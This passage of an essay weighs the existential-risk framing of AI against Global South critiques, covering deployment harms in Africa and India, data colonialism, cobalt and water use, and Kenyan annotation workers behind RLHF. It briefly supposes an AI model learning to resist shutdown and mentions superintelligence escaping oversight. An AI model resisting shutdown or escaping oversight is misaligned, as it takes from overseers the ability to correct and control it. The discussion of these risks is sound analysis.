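Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, direct a similar argument at popular writing on human extinction and global catastrophic risk. They ask whose world these writers expect to end, and conclude that the aim of the genre is to secure white futures. They turn instead to futures imagined by Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour.

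The claim about motive is hard to establish because a plan to protect everybody from a pandemic could look much the same on paper as a plan to protect only white people. It would be easier to check whom a plan protects and who pays for it. Not everyone who writes about oppression wants to give up talk of the end of the world. *Apocalypse from Below* describes political theorists who have spent the past decade trying to reclaim it.

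These arguments use "world" to mean a way of living together, with its own laws, places and relations. A world in this sense can end while people survive, and the survivors know things about living through catastrophe that researchers in Bostrom's field have hardly asked them about. Other peoples left no survivors, and *Endgame Philosophy* quotes the activist Winona LaDuke's figure of more than 2,000 Indigenous nations extinct in the western hemisphere.

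This argument does not make human extinction less bad. Whyte describes a practice of asking what one's ancestors and descendants would make of what people are doing now. Extinction would end that practice for every people at once, so his own philosophy gives a strong reason to fear it. The argument counts more against the idea of an "OK outcome". By Bostrom's rule, a future in which conquerors destroyed every Indigenous society would be OK, provided that humanity as a whole kept its potential.

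### Harm after the model leaves the laboratory

Liz Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, criticises what AI safety institutes test for. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risk from deployment risk. Model risk comes from what a system can do, such as deceive people, attack computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risk comes from how institutions use a system in a given place.

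A model can pass every test for the first kind and still do harm in a new country because the institutions around it are different. Orembo gives ordinary examples. A credit-scoring system shuts out informal workers. A government introduces a digital identity that nobody can really refuse, or a welfare system with no way to appeal. A medical translation model fails in a language its developers never tested. She cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machines have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

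Common safety measures may not help much where the institutions they rely on are weak. A company's transparency report, for example, may change nothing unless journalists read it, a regulator follows it up and a court can enforce the law. In Liu and colleagues' terms, safety tests measure the hazard but not a society's vulnerability to it.

Orembo calls deployment risks existential because of their "slow violence", the writer Rob Nixon's term for environmental damage that builds up in the lives of the poor. She could make her case without calling them existential. A mistranslated prescription can kill a patient, which is reason enough to test medical translation in the languages patients speak. She also says that the concerns about frontier models are legitimate and deserve serious attention.

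Her distinction classifies harms by their source, not by how large they could be. The two kinds of risk also combine. If a model helped someone create a new pathogen, that would be a model risk, but the number of deaths would depend on hospitals, laboratories and public trust. A country with few intensive-care beds could well be in more danger from it than Sweden.

### What the Indian catalogue leaves out

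The *ASTRA* catalogue details the risks of deploying AI in India. Aggarwal and colleagues, most of them at Ashoka University, took cases, mainly from education and lending, and grouped them into 37 classes of risk by what had gone wrong. One class is caste bias, which they say Western lists lack. It covers credit models that treat upper-caste people's financial habits as the normal sign of a trustworthy borrower. Another covers poor connections, as when an attendance system can't send its data during an outage and the official database records the school as closed. They also count missed benefits as a risk, as when a farming tool helps large farms but smallholders can't get online to use it.

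Some entries are based on news reports, while others read like hypothetical scenarios, such as one in which a foreign hacking group gradually corrupts a lender's training data. The catalogue is therefore more useful for identifying possible harms than for estimating how often they occur.

Aggarwal and colleagues deliberately exclude existential and catastrophic risks as speculative in India's present circumstances, though they think such risks merit serious inquiry. Their list of exclusions begins with superintelligence that escapes human oversight. It also includes economy-wide job losses and digital colonialism, except where digital colonialism causes an observable incident in an Indian system. By asking for evidence from present deployments, this Global South team excludes Bostrom's main fear and much of Singh and Vale's. They do keep one class for dangerous capabilities, such as a model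 giving instructions for making harmful biological compounds.

The document also shows how loosely the word "existential" is now used. In the list of exclusions, it refers to dangers such as a machine that threatens human existence. Earlier, Aggarwal and colleagues write that cognitive decline, labour market disruption and digital addiction include "some of the most existential threats posed by AI". They exclude these too, because they count something as a safety risk only if a new version of the software could fix it. Orembo's translation failure would meet that test, but a welfare office's refusal to hear appeals probably would not.

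### When small harms add up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to connect the two sides. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she argues that social risks could lead to existential ones. She is responding to the habit of treating the two as separate, as Geoffrey Hinton did in a 2023 interview when he said that Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from his own and not "existentially serious".

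In the usual picture, which she calls decisive, a very capable AI causes one abrupt event that kills everyone or ends civilisation. In her accumulative alternative, many smaller disruptions weaken the systems that societies rely on, until a further shock causes a collapse from which nobody can recover. A disturbance first spreads through connected systems, then failures make one another worse, and past some critical point even a small shock can cause the collapse.

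Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public argument nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch everyone, so people trust them less and resist, and governments respond by watching more closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but they arrive together and make one another worse.

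Kasirzadeh keeps Bostrom's threshold for existential risk. Both types of existential risk she describes end in a loss that humanity can't undo, and she says explicitly that not all social risks are existential. Her account gives critics of present-day AI a way to argue that their concerns belong on the existential risk agenda without changing the definition that defenders of the framing use.

It is less clear that the collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from plagues and wars that looked like the end of everything, so worsening conditions do not by themselves show that recovery is impossible. She leaves it to other work to establish where the critical thresholds lie.

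The accumulative view may also help decolonial critics less than it seems to, because it makes a local harm existential only as a step towards everyone's ruin. If a credit model wrongly rejects a borrower in Nairobi, her case would matter because it weakens the global system, and it probably does so very little. Failures spread furthest through tightly connected systems such as large financial markets and power grids, many of which are in rich countries. Someone who acted on the accumulative view might therefore spend more on protecting banks in London and New York without spending more on informal workers in Kenya.

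### Saying whose existence is at stake

A wider definition of existential risk brings neglected harms into view. Orembo's untested languages and the Indian school that a database marks as closed are real problems, and a safety researcher who thought only about rogue superintelligence would miss them. But researchers who paid attention to vulnerability, and to places where developers don't usually test, could find these problems just as well without calling them existential.

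Broadening the term "existential" would obscure a distinction that Bostrom used it to draw. He set existential risks apart partly because people can't manage them by trial and error. A lender that wrongly rejects applicants can hear their complaints, change its model and compensate them, even if in practice lenders often don't. After extinction, nobody would be left to make such corrections, so people have to prevent it the first time.

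The original meaning is not perfectly settled. Greaves writes that it is not completely clear what "existential catastrophe" amounts to, and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. But these disputes are about how to describe a loss on the scale of humanity's whole future, so they don't make unemployment an existential catastrophe.

Harms that don't strike everyone can also be irreversible. A people that has been wiped out can't learn from the mistake either. This suggests using "existential" only for permanent harms and always saying whose existence is at stake. "Existential risk" on its own would keep Bostrom's meaning. "Existential for" a named people would mean the permanent destruction of that people or its way of life. Other harms, however bad, would be called by their own names rather than "existential".

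| Case | Who loses | Could they recover? | Suggested term |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone | Humanity | No | Existential risk, decisive |
| Smaller AI failures build up to a permanent collapse | Humanity | No | Existential risk, accumulative |
| A permanent world order keeps most people in misery | Humanity, through its lost potential | No | Existential risk, by flawed realization |
| A state uses AI to help destroy one people | That people | No | Existential for that people |
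| Chatbots replace most of a country's call-centre workers | Workers, their families and the national economy | Usually, though slowly | Mass unemployment |
| A credit model shuts out informal workers | Those workers | Yes, if the lender changes the model | Financial exclusion |

It is not always clear which cases belong in the fourth row. Whyte's people, the Potawatomi, survived removal and still maintain many of their relationships with the land in memory and philosophy. An outsider might therefore say that they have recovered, while a Potawatomi person might disagree. The people concerned are better placed than an outside risk analyst to judge whether they have recovered.

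Specifying who would suffer the loss would also make some arguments easier to test. To show that autonomous weapons pose an existential threat in the South, Singh and Vale would have to say which people the weapons could destroy and why the loss would be permanent. Followers of Bostrom would have to say which people they meant before dismissing a people's destruction as merely local. Orembo's credit-scoring system would still need fixing even though it appears in the bottom row, because regulators also act on harms that don't threaten the species, such as faulty car brakes.

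## Data colonialism and the extraction of minerals, water and power

The critics' third claim is that companies building AI take data, labour and minerals from poorer countries on bad terms and keep the profits, much as empires did. Assessing this claim doesn't require settling what "existential" means. Whether it is colonial to record someone's bus journey depends mostly on what "colonial" means, but people can estimate how much Congolese cobalt goes into data centres.

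### What companies take

The best-known theory of data colonialism comes from the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias. They set it out for an academic audience in *Data colonialism* (2018) and have since expanded it in two books.

Couldry and Mejias told the LSE Review of Books that the old colonialism grabbed land, resources and labour, while the new one grabs "the daily flow of our lives" in the form of data. Suppose a woman in Lagos uses a free map app to get to work. The app records her route, her stops and how long the journey took. The company can use this record to sell advertising or improve its product, or keep it because investors expect it to be worth something one day. She did no work for the company in the ordinary sense and received no wage, but the company profits from her journey. On Couldry and Mejias's definition, data colonialism begins when someone turns part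 of life into data in order to make money, so scanning her family photographs for her own use would not count.

Those taking the data are mainly large technology companies in the United States and China. Governments have done little to stop them, partly because officials often want access to it too.

Couldry and Mejias emphasise that companies justify taking data by describing it as abundant, ownerless and useless until someone with advanced technology refines it, just as colonisers once described land and labour. The economic historian Karl Polanyi held that markets treat land, labour and money as commodities even though nobody produced them for sale. In *AI and the Epistemologies of the South*, the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos (2024) adds personal data to Polanyi's list.

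Couldry and Mejias also trace a colonial precedent for the "I agree" button to the Requerimiento, a text that Spanish conquerors read aloud to Indigenous people in the Americas. The historian Quinn Slobodian retells this history in *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter. The text told listeners to accept Spanish rule and the Catholic Church or face dispossession and enslavement. They didn't understand it, so they couldn't really consent. Few people understand the terms and conditions they accept online either, though the penalty for declining is usually much milder.

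One difficulty is that taking data is less like taking land than the word "landgrab" suggests, because data can be copied. A farmer who loses her land can't farm it, but the woman in Lagos can still make her journey to work after the company has recorded it. Her loss is still real, because she has no control over how others use the record and no share of what they earn from it.

The theory also took shape around social media and search engines. It fits language models less well, because people chose to publish much of the text used to train them. Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, note that developers often scrape such material from the web without consent. This objection is closer to an author's complaint about copying than to one about surveillance.

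### Why they call it colonialism

A reader might still ask what the word "colonialism" adds, since capitalism has long turned things into commodities. Couldry and Mejias (2022), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, answer that industrial capitalism grew out of resources that European powers had gathered from their colonies. They cite the historian Sven Beckert, who writes that slavery, colonialism and forced labour were at capitalism's core, and that the close control of workers had its first great success on the cotton plantations of the American South. They reason that if colonialism made capitalism possible, an account of the data economy should begin before capitalism.

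When Thatcher and colleagues proposed the term "data colonialism" in 2016, they meant it as a metaphor, and their explanation still rested on capitalism. Couldry and Mejias mean it literally. They distinguish a weaker claim, that the legacy of old empires shapes how technology companies operate today, from a stronger one, that taking data is a new seizure of resources on a par with the one that began historical colonialism. The weaker claim would cover Free Basics, a Facebook programme that offered limited free internet access in Africa and elsewhere. Couldry and Mejias defend the stronger claim and expect the new seizure to lay the foundations for another stage of capitalism, as the first one did.

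Calling these practices colonialism affects which remedies seem adequate. Shoshana Zuboff describes many of the same practices in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, but treats them as a recent deviation that governments could rein in. Couldry and Mejias see them as part of a five-century history, so they think government restraint would not be enough and a society would have to change how it lives and governs itself.

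The history supports the claim that colonialism helped to build capitalism, but it doesn't by itself show that a map app is colonial. Couldry and Mejias rely on a definition to argue that it is. They hold that colonial methods always varied, while colonialism always involved a vision of the world's resources as something a few people were entitled to claim. The data industry fits this broad definition fairly easily, but so would much else, such as a company that patents a gene or buys up a country's water utilities.

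The theory of data colonialism is also too broad to support the argument that AI takes from poorer countries in particular. Couldry and Mejias think that companies can extract data wherever there are people, from a teenager in California as well as one in Accra. They do say that the effects are worse where data colonialism overlaps with the legacy of historical colonialism. But as Muldoon and Wu point out, Couldry and Mejias wrote in 2019 that North–South and East–West divisions "no longer matter in the same way".

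### Theories with a map

Michael Kwet, a South African scholar, uses South Africa as a case study in *Digital colonialism* (2019) to argue that American companies exercise imperial control through software, hardware and network connections. A later essay by Kwet with the same main title defines digital colonialism as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. Kwet focuses on American power and thinks that talk of two rival technological empires is misleading. He cites estimates that American companies took 76 percent of the profits of the world's largest listed software and services firms, while Chinese companies took 10 percent. In hardware and equipment, the shares were 63 percent and 6 percent. He adds that most of China's technology industry is dominant only inside China.

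Kwet's most detailed example is schools. When he wrote, Microsoft had contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial education departments and trained teachers to use its products. It had also proposed that the national department collect data on pupils "for the lifecycle of the user", from school into adulthood for those who kept their accounts. Kwet argues that children who learn on one company's software grow up to prefer it, including those who become programmers. Data then strengthens the company's position, because better data improves the service, which attracts more users, who produce more data.

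Couldry and Mejias think Kwet has mostly described surveillance capitalism in a place that empires left poor, and says too little about China. His profit figures are also several years old. But his account has the advantage of being testable. If South African schools moved to South African-owned software, or Chinese companies won the contracts, his account of American control would fit the country less well.

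The third theory comes from *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020). Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, a leading AI company, when they wrote it with Png. The three distinguish the end of colonial rule over territory from the unfinished task of undoing colonial habits in economics, language and thought. They use "algorithmic coloniality" for the way algorithms carry such habits into decisions about who gets what. One of their examples is a program widely used in American hospitals, which chose patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Because the program used spending as a stand-in for need, it rejected Black patients at a higher rate than white ones.

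That example involves no foreign power and no transfer of wealth from South to North, so "racism" might describe it just as well. Mohamed and colleagues care more about changing how researchers work than about proving that AI is colonial. They want researchers to examine the assumptions in their own methods, to learn from the people they usually study or instruct, and to build political communities across those divides. They also warn that dividing the world into "the West and the rest" can oversimplify people's actual lives.

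James Muldoon and Boxi Wu argue that inequalities in AI production continue those of historical colonialism, forming what they call the colonial supply chain of AI. Their argument comes closest to the one that critics of the existential risk framing usually make. Stable, well-paid jobs are in Western technology hubs, while companies send insecure, low-paid and dangerous work to the majority world. The main evidence for this is the pay and conditions of annotation workers. Muldoon and Wu add that developers present Western ways of knowing as universal, which leaves little room for other ideas of what AI could be.

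| Theory | What it treats as colonial | Who holds the power | Main victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data colonialism (Couldry and Mejias) | Turning human life into data for profit | Companies in the US and China | People everywhere, former colonies most |
| Digital colonialism (Kwet) | Owning another country's software, hardware and networks | US companies and the US state | Countries of the Global South |
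| Algorithmic coloniality (Mohamed and colleagues) | Repeating colonial hierarchies in automated decisions | Developers and institutions that use AI | Marginalised groups in any country |
| Colonial supply chain (Muldoon and Wu) | Sending the worst work South and the profits North | Western technology companies | Workers in the majority world |

### The trouble with being "data rich"

Officials and investors sometimes call Southern countries "data rich", implying that data, like oil, could pay for development. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, objected to this in an interview that the AI Now Institute published ahead of the 2026 AI summit in India. In her view, the phrase encourages rich countries to once again take what their own economies need and leave greater inequality behind.

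Hao thinks a country without capital wants a say, and the easiest things for it to offer are its people, minerals and data. She doesn't think the governments concerned are foolish, and she partly blames colonialism for leaving them with so little else. But she thinks the bargain is a bad one, because countries that hand over their data give the richer side more power to set the agenda. She quotes Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, who run the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, as saying, "They took our land and then tried to sell it back to us." They say the same is happening with data.

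Te Hiku is also her example of an alternative. The station had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, a language that colonial policy almost destroyed, and too few fluent speakers with the time to transcribe them. It built its own speech recognition tool, consulted the community throughout and refused to give the recordings to large technology companies. The colonial comparison applies directly here, since the people whose language was suppressed now decide who may profit from the recordings.

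Hao wants countries other than the United States and China to stop copying Silicon Valley's very large models and to build small, specialised ones for their own problems. This is good advice for transcription or managing a power grid. It helps less where people want a general assistant that can draft a contract and explain a blood test. If a government declined to supply one, its citizens might use an American or Chinese product anyway.

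### How much cobalt goes into AI

Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, prefers the term "AI colonialism" to "data colonialism" because it also covers the energy and raw materials that AI systems use. Cobalt is critics' usual example. Kwet wrote that over 70 percent of all cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and that fourteen Congolese families were suing Apple, Tesla, Alphabet, Dell and Microsoft, which they accused of benefiting from child labour in the mines. In March 2024 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of that case. It held that buying cobalt through a global supply chain did not make the companies partners in a venture with the people who ran the mines.

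Mbali Hlophe, an ANC member of the provincial legislature in Gauteng, South Africa, links cobalt mining directly to AI. In the Daily Maverick, she describes miners in Lualaba Province, some of them children, who dig cobalt by hand in tunnels that regularly collapse. She writes that this cobalt reaches data centres in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen, where it "powers the servers" that train advanced AI. She compares this with South Africa's 1913 Natives Land Act, which forced Black South Africans off their land and into migrant labour in the mines.

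The mining conditions she describes are real, but their link to servers is weak. Cobalt matters mostly for rechargeable batteries, which power cars, phones and laptops. Data centres run on mains electricity and need batteries mainly as a backup. If builders added 20 gigawatts of data centres in a year, each with enough batteries to run at full load for ten minutes, and all the batteries were of a cobalt-rich type with 0.2 kilograms of cobalt per kilowatt-hour, they would need roughly 670 tonnes of cobalt.

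20 million kilowatts × 1/6 hour = 3.3 million kilowatt-hours

3.3 million kilowatt-hours × 0.2 kilograms = about 670 tonnes of cobalt

The Cobalt Institute, the industry's trade body, estimated that world cobalt demand exceeded 200,000 tonnes in 2024 and that electric vehicles accounted for a little over two-fifths of it. On these assumptions, data centres would account for about 0.3 percent of demand, and electric vehicles would use more than a hundred times as much. Phones, laptops and other portable devices also use far more cobalt than data centres.

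The estimate is probably too high for batteries, because many backup batteries contain no cobalt, but it leaves out the small amounts in chips and disk drives. Even if the true figure were ten times larger, it would be only about 3 percent, and that would cover all data centres, including those that stream films and store email.

If every AI data centre closed, the same people would probably still mine cobalt in the same tunnels in Lualaba to supply carmakers and phone makers. It is therefore wrong to say that AI causes the mining, if that means there would be much less of it without AI. It is more accurate to say that some of the companies that build AI also sell phones and laptops, and profit from cobalt through those products. That is a good reason to hold Apple or Microsoft responsible for checking its suppliers, but not to object to large language models in particular.

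Similar reasoning applies to lithium mining on the salt flats of Chile, Argentina and Bolivia, since most lithium also goes into batteries, mainly for vehicles. Companies there pump up brine and let the water evaporate in some of the driest places on Earth, and nearby Indigenous communities have long fought over the water. AI companies could come to use more lithium if they install very large batteries to steady their power supply, but carmakers created the market for it.

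Kwet's evidence on lithium mostly concerns wages. Around 2021, mine workers earned about $1,430 to $3,000 a month in Chile and sometimes as little as $300 in Argentina, compared with about $9,000 in Australia. The cost of living and the type of mine explain some of the gap. Australia exports lithium too, so exporting a raw material doesn't have to leave workers poor. Australia was also once a group of British colonies, though the settlers gained far more from colonisation than the Aboriginal people whose land they took.

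### Water in Santiago and electricity elsewhere

Damage from water and electricity use is easier to trace to a particular building. In Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, residents opposed a Google data centre that, under its original plans, could have drawn about 169 litres of groundwater a second, or 14.6 million litres a day, to cool its machines. The region had already endured years of drought. In February 2024 an environmental court partly overturned the permit because the assessment hadn't properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google said later that year that it would restart the permit process with an air-cooled design.

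This case supports the critics better than cobalt does. An American company would have drawn the water from one aquifer, and much of the benefit would have gone to people and shareholders elsewhere. But Google planned the site before the chatbot boom, to run its services in general, so even here AI is only part of the explanation. The residents also gained a lot from their challenge. Chile had a court that could examine the permit and order changes, and a community in a country without one might have got the original design. However, air cooling usually uses more electricity than water cooling.

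Electricity fits the colonial picture least well, at least globally. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and that more than four-fifths of this use was in the United States, China and Europe. Most of the power plants and substations that serve data centres are therefore near people in rich countries. But a single large data centre can still strain a small national grid, and where many homes have no reliable supply, it is fair to ask why a data centre should get one first.

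### Conquest, middlemen and willing governments

Many people find the word "colonialism" offensive or silly where there has been no invasion. Segura and Waisbord argued in 2019 that the methods of data colonialism aren't colonial because they involve no brutal physical violence, and that "data extractivism" would be a more accurate name. Couldry and Mejias agree that the difference is real, but reply that colonisers also used law, science and record-keeping to dispossess people, increasingly so as their rule became established.

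That is true, but soldiers and police enforced the colonial land register, and nobody uses force against people who decline to open a social media account. The reply is more convincing where people cannot refuse in practice, as when a school requires a child to use one company's software or a government gives a foreign platform access to its welfare records. Where people can easily refuse, "extraction" seems the more accurate word, and regulators would lose nothing they need by using it.

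Chinese firms own or control many of Congo's large industrial cobalt mines, which is more of a problem for some versions of the theory than for others. Couldry and Mejias can accommodate this, since they treat China and the West as the two poles of data colonialism. Muldoon and Wu describe profits flowing to Western technology companies, and Kwet focuses on American empire, so both accounts need additions to explain the Chinese role. In any case, the presence of Chinese owners does not undermine the claim that the miners are exploited.

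Southern elites also take part in this extraction, and Slobodian's Ideas Letter essay gives the best historical account of their role. He argues that empires governed cheaply through local rulers and compradors, the middlemen who grew rich supplying foreign traders, rather than through the total domination from the centre that critics often picture. A South African official who signs a contract with Microsoft is therefore not evidence against the colonial comparison. Slobodian complains that writers on data colonialism have neglected such people because they prefer a simple story of colonisers and victims.

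However, if this answer treats a government that refuses investment as resisting colonialism and one that welcomes it as co-opted, then nothing a government does could count against the theory. A fair test would look at the terms of the deal, including whether the country can get out of it, who owns the building, who pays tax, and whether the people whose water or records are at stake had any say. Casilli, another scholar whom Couldry and Mejias discuss, warned in 2017 against treating every unequal relation between countries as neocolonial, because that casts formerly colonised countries as mere victims who cannot act or change.

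Brazil's government has challenged Elon Musk's platform X in court and encouraged companies to store data and build data centres at home, in the name of "digital sovereignty". Slobodian compares this with the campaigns of the 1970s and 1980s, when Southern governments demanded control of their own communications, whereas a critic who opposes data centres as such would have to call it self-inflicted extraction. Decolonial writers tend to be wary of such projects because control can pass to a national elite.

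Slobodian also argues that users are partly beneficiaries, since they get pleasure and convenience from these services and more than half of Americans own shares in technology companies, directly or through their pensions. He suggests calling such people "digital creoles", both exploited and enriched. He acknowledges that his argument is mostly about the Global North. It weakens the universal version of the theory more than the others, because an American whose pension rises with Google's share price gets some compensation for his data, while a miner in Lualaba or a householder in Cerrillos probably gets none.

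### Ownership and machine autonomy

In all these theories, the danger of AI comes from who owns it and on what terms, even when it does exactly what its owner wants. An obedient model could still collect a nation's school records or help a company drive down wages, and better control over the model would make it more useful for those purposes. The existential risk framing, by contrast, includes the danger that a system stops doing what any owner wants.

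The harms of extraction don't rule out the danger of losing control of AI. Suppose a cooperative in Nairobi owned a very capable model, trained on freely given data, and shared the profits fairly. If the model learned to resist being shut down, the members would be in as much trouble as the shareholders of an American company. Evidence about cobalt, school contracts or aquifers has no bearing on whether that could happen, and proof that it could happen wouldn't make the school contracts fair.

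Extraction and existential risk are linked in the argument that AI companies make for their own power. In the AI Now Institute interview, Hao compares these companies to empires with a civilising mission. In this account, they claim to bring progress, and they say they should control AI because it could devastate humanity if it went rogue or fell into the hands of a "bad actor". The criticism is about how companies use the fear, so it would be fair even if the fear were justified. If AI could kill everyone, that would be a strong reason for outside control of every company that builds it, including the ones that gave the warning.

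The small, specialised models that Hao prefers would reduce both dangers where people adopted them, because a program that only transcribes te reo Māori could not take control of anything. But her advice is for countries other than the United States and China, and those two produce most of the largest models.

Some critics of extraction also take the risks of advanced AI seriously. Mohamed and colleagues discuss the Asilomar principles of 2017, an early set of AI guidelines that covered autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence. They call both "critical issues" but object that the guidelines overlooked conflict zones in developing countries, where new risks to peace and security are felt first. In the Daily Maverick, Hlophe goes further and proposes that African governments sell their minerals only to buyers who comply with international AI safety standards.

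Judging by the cobalt figures, it would be hard to stop AI companies with an embargo on cobalt alone. They need so little that they could buy it from almost any holder, and an embargo strict enough to stop them would hit carmakers and phone makers first. Congo showed that it can restrict the whole market when it suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, but its aim was to raise the price.

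## The annotation workers behind AI models

Some people in poorer countries filter, label, write and rank the material that companies use to train and correct AI models. This annotation work is tied to AI more directly than Congolese cobalt mining is, since most of that cobalt goes into cars and phones. Muldoon and Wu count annotation as part of AI's colonial supply chain. The evidence about it is also better than the evidence about cobalt, because reporters have seen contracts and payslips and researchers have surveyed hundreds of workers.

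### Where human work enters a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it from the web. Nobody labels all that text by hand, because there is far too much of it. Companies need people for four other jobs:

- Filtering: workers label samples of unwanted text, such as descriptions of child abuse, and a smaller program learns from the labels to find and remove similar text before training.
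- Toxicity labelling: workers mark passages as hateful, violent or sexually abusive, and the labels train a detector that checks a chatbot's answers before users see them.
- Demonstration: workers get a request, such as one to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and write the answer a good assistant would give. The model then learns to imitate these answers.
- Ranking: the model writes several answers to the same request, and workers put them in order from best to worst.

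Companies use the rankings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score, r, that predicts which of two answers a worker would choose. The usual formula is:

probability that a worker prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have the same score, the predicted chance that a worker will prefer A is 50 percent. If A scores two points more than B, the chance is about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the workers' actual choices as closely as possible. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, so a limited number of human choices can guide a very large amount of training. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors. A worker who ranked nine answers supplied 36 comparisons, one for each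 pair.

### A shift in Nairobi

The best-documented case involves Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote fluently but was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks because its training text contained so many of them. OpenAI decided to build a detector, as Facebook had already done for hate speech, and needed labelled examples to train it. From November 2021, it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco firm with an office in Nairobi that markets itself as an "ethical AI" company. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published by TIME in January 2023, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and anonymous interviews with four of the workers.

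About three dozen people did the labelling, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They read passages of around 100 to well over 1,000 words and chose a label for each. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which allows two to four minutes for each. Sama said the number was 70, or nearly eight minutes each.

The right label wasn't always obvious. In March 2022, a worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a pornographic story counted as sexual violence if a character is raped and later begins to reciprocate. The document that records her question contains no reply. She could only have noticed the problem by reading the story closely, so labeling carefully probably meant absorbing more of the content.

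### What OpenAI paid and what the workers kept

Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Perrigo and Sama give different figures for what the workers earned after tax.

| Workers | Take-home pay per hour | Share of $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior labellers, minimum (Perrigo) | $1.32 | 10.6% |
| Junior labellers who exceeded every target (Perrigo) | $1.44 | 11.5% |
| Senior labellers who checked the others' work, maximum (Perrigo) | $2.00 | 16% |
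| Sama's own range | $1.46 to $3.74 | 11.7% to 29.9% |

Sama would not say which jobs earned salaries near the top of its range, but it said the $12.50 also had to cover buildings and equipment, benefits, team leaders and quality checkers. This is reasonable, and the share alone doesn't show how much profit Sama made.

The contracts were small for OpenAI. They were worth about $200,000 in total, enough for 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Workers paid $1.32 to $2 an hour would have earned about $21,000 to $32,000 for those hours, so doubling their pay would have cost OpenAI about that much more, plus tax. When the story appeared, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion.

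Junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was so explicit. For someone working five nine-hour shifts a week, the bonus came to less than 40 cents an hour.

### The harm and the companies' answers

All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic scene in which bestiality took place in front of a child. "That was torture," he said, adding that reading such passages left him disturbed by the end of each week. The workers were entitled to see counsellors, but all four said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because managers wanted more output. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones.

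Sama said it was "incorrect" that workers had access only to group sessions. It said they could see licensed therapists, individually or in groups, at any time. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered individual counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit material and let them refuse work without penalty.

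The accounts of four people out of about 36 can't show how common the harm was, but Sama's conduct supports their claim that the material was dangerous. It ended the OpenAI work eight months early, and workers said managers told them the company did not want to expose its employees to such content again. A second OpenAI project, begun in February 2022, had also gone wrong. Sama had been collecting sexual and violent images, and a billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and blamed a miscommunication. Workers also heard that Sama cancelled the work because TIME had just published a damaging story about its work for Facebook.

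Critics find the case telling because the work was supposed to make a chatbot safe. ChatGPT's users saw less abusive text because workers in Nairobi had read so much of it. OpenAI told TIME that filtering was "a necessary step" towards reducing harmful content. It probably was, since a detector needs examples to learn to recognise abuse, and someone had to read them. Police officers and paramedics also see terrible things to protect other people, and a decent employer gives them training, rest, good pay and proper care afterwards. The problem at Sama was the terms of the work, which could have been improved without making the detector worse.

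The case is also awkward for people who worry about extinction, because RLHF came partly from researchers with that worry. Paul Christiano, who backed the September 2026 warning about loss of control, was the lead author of the 2017 paper that made the method well known. He and his colleagues wanted machines to learn goals that people find hard to write down. The method relies on human judgement, which AI companies soon found they could buy most cheaply in poor countries.

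### The court cases in Kenya

The main Kenyan lawsuits concern Facebook's content moderators, who remove posts from the platform, not the people who labelled text for OpenAI. The two jobs overlap because a moderator's decisions can also train automatic filters. Sama employed people for both.

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts at Sama, sued in 2022. He says Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. About 185 other moderators sued in 2023, after Sama stopped doing moderation work and cut their jobs. They say Majorel, the contractor that replaced Sama, blacklisted them. Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that it had no activities in Kenya and had not employed the moderators directly. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the cases against Meta could go ahead, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. But it overturned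 an order that would have suspended the dismissals and kept the moderators on salary in the meantime.

Little has happened since then. The labour court postponed its expected rulings in February 2026, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. In April it ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. allAfrica's headline presented this as the court backing the moderators, but the order only moved the case to its next phase. The larger group's case was before the court again on 19 October 2026. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) lists their allegations, including human trafficking, forced labour and union-busting, and notes that none has yet been established. The appeal ruling still matters because it means that hiring through a contractor doesn't automatically put a foreign company beyond the reach of Kenyan courts.

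### Unions and associations

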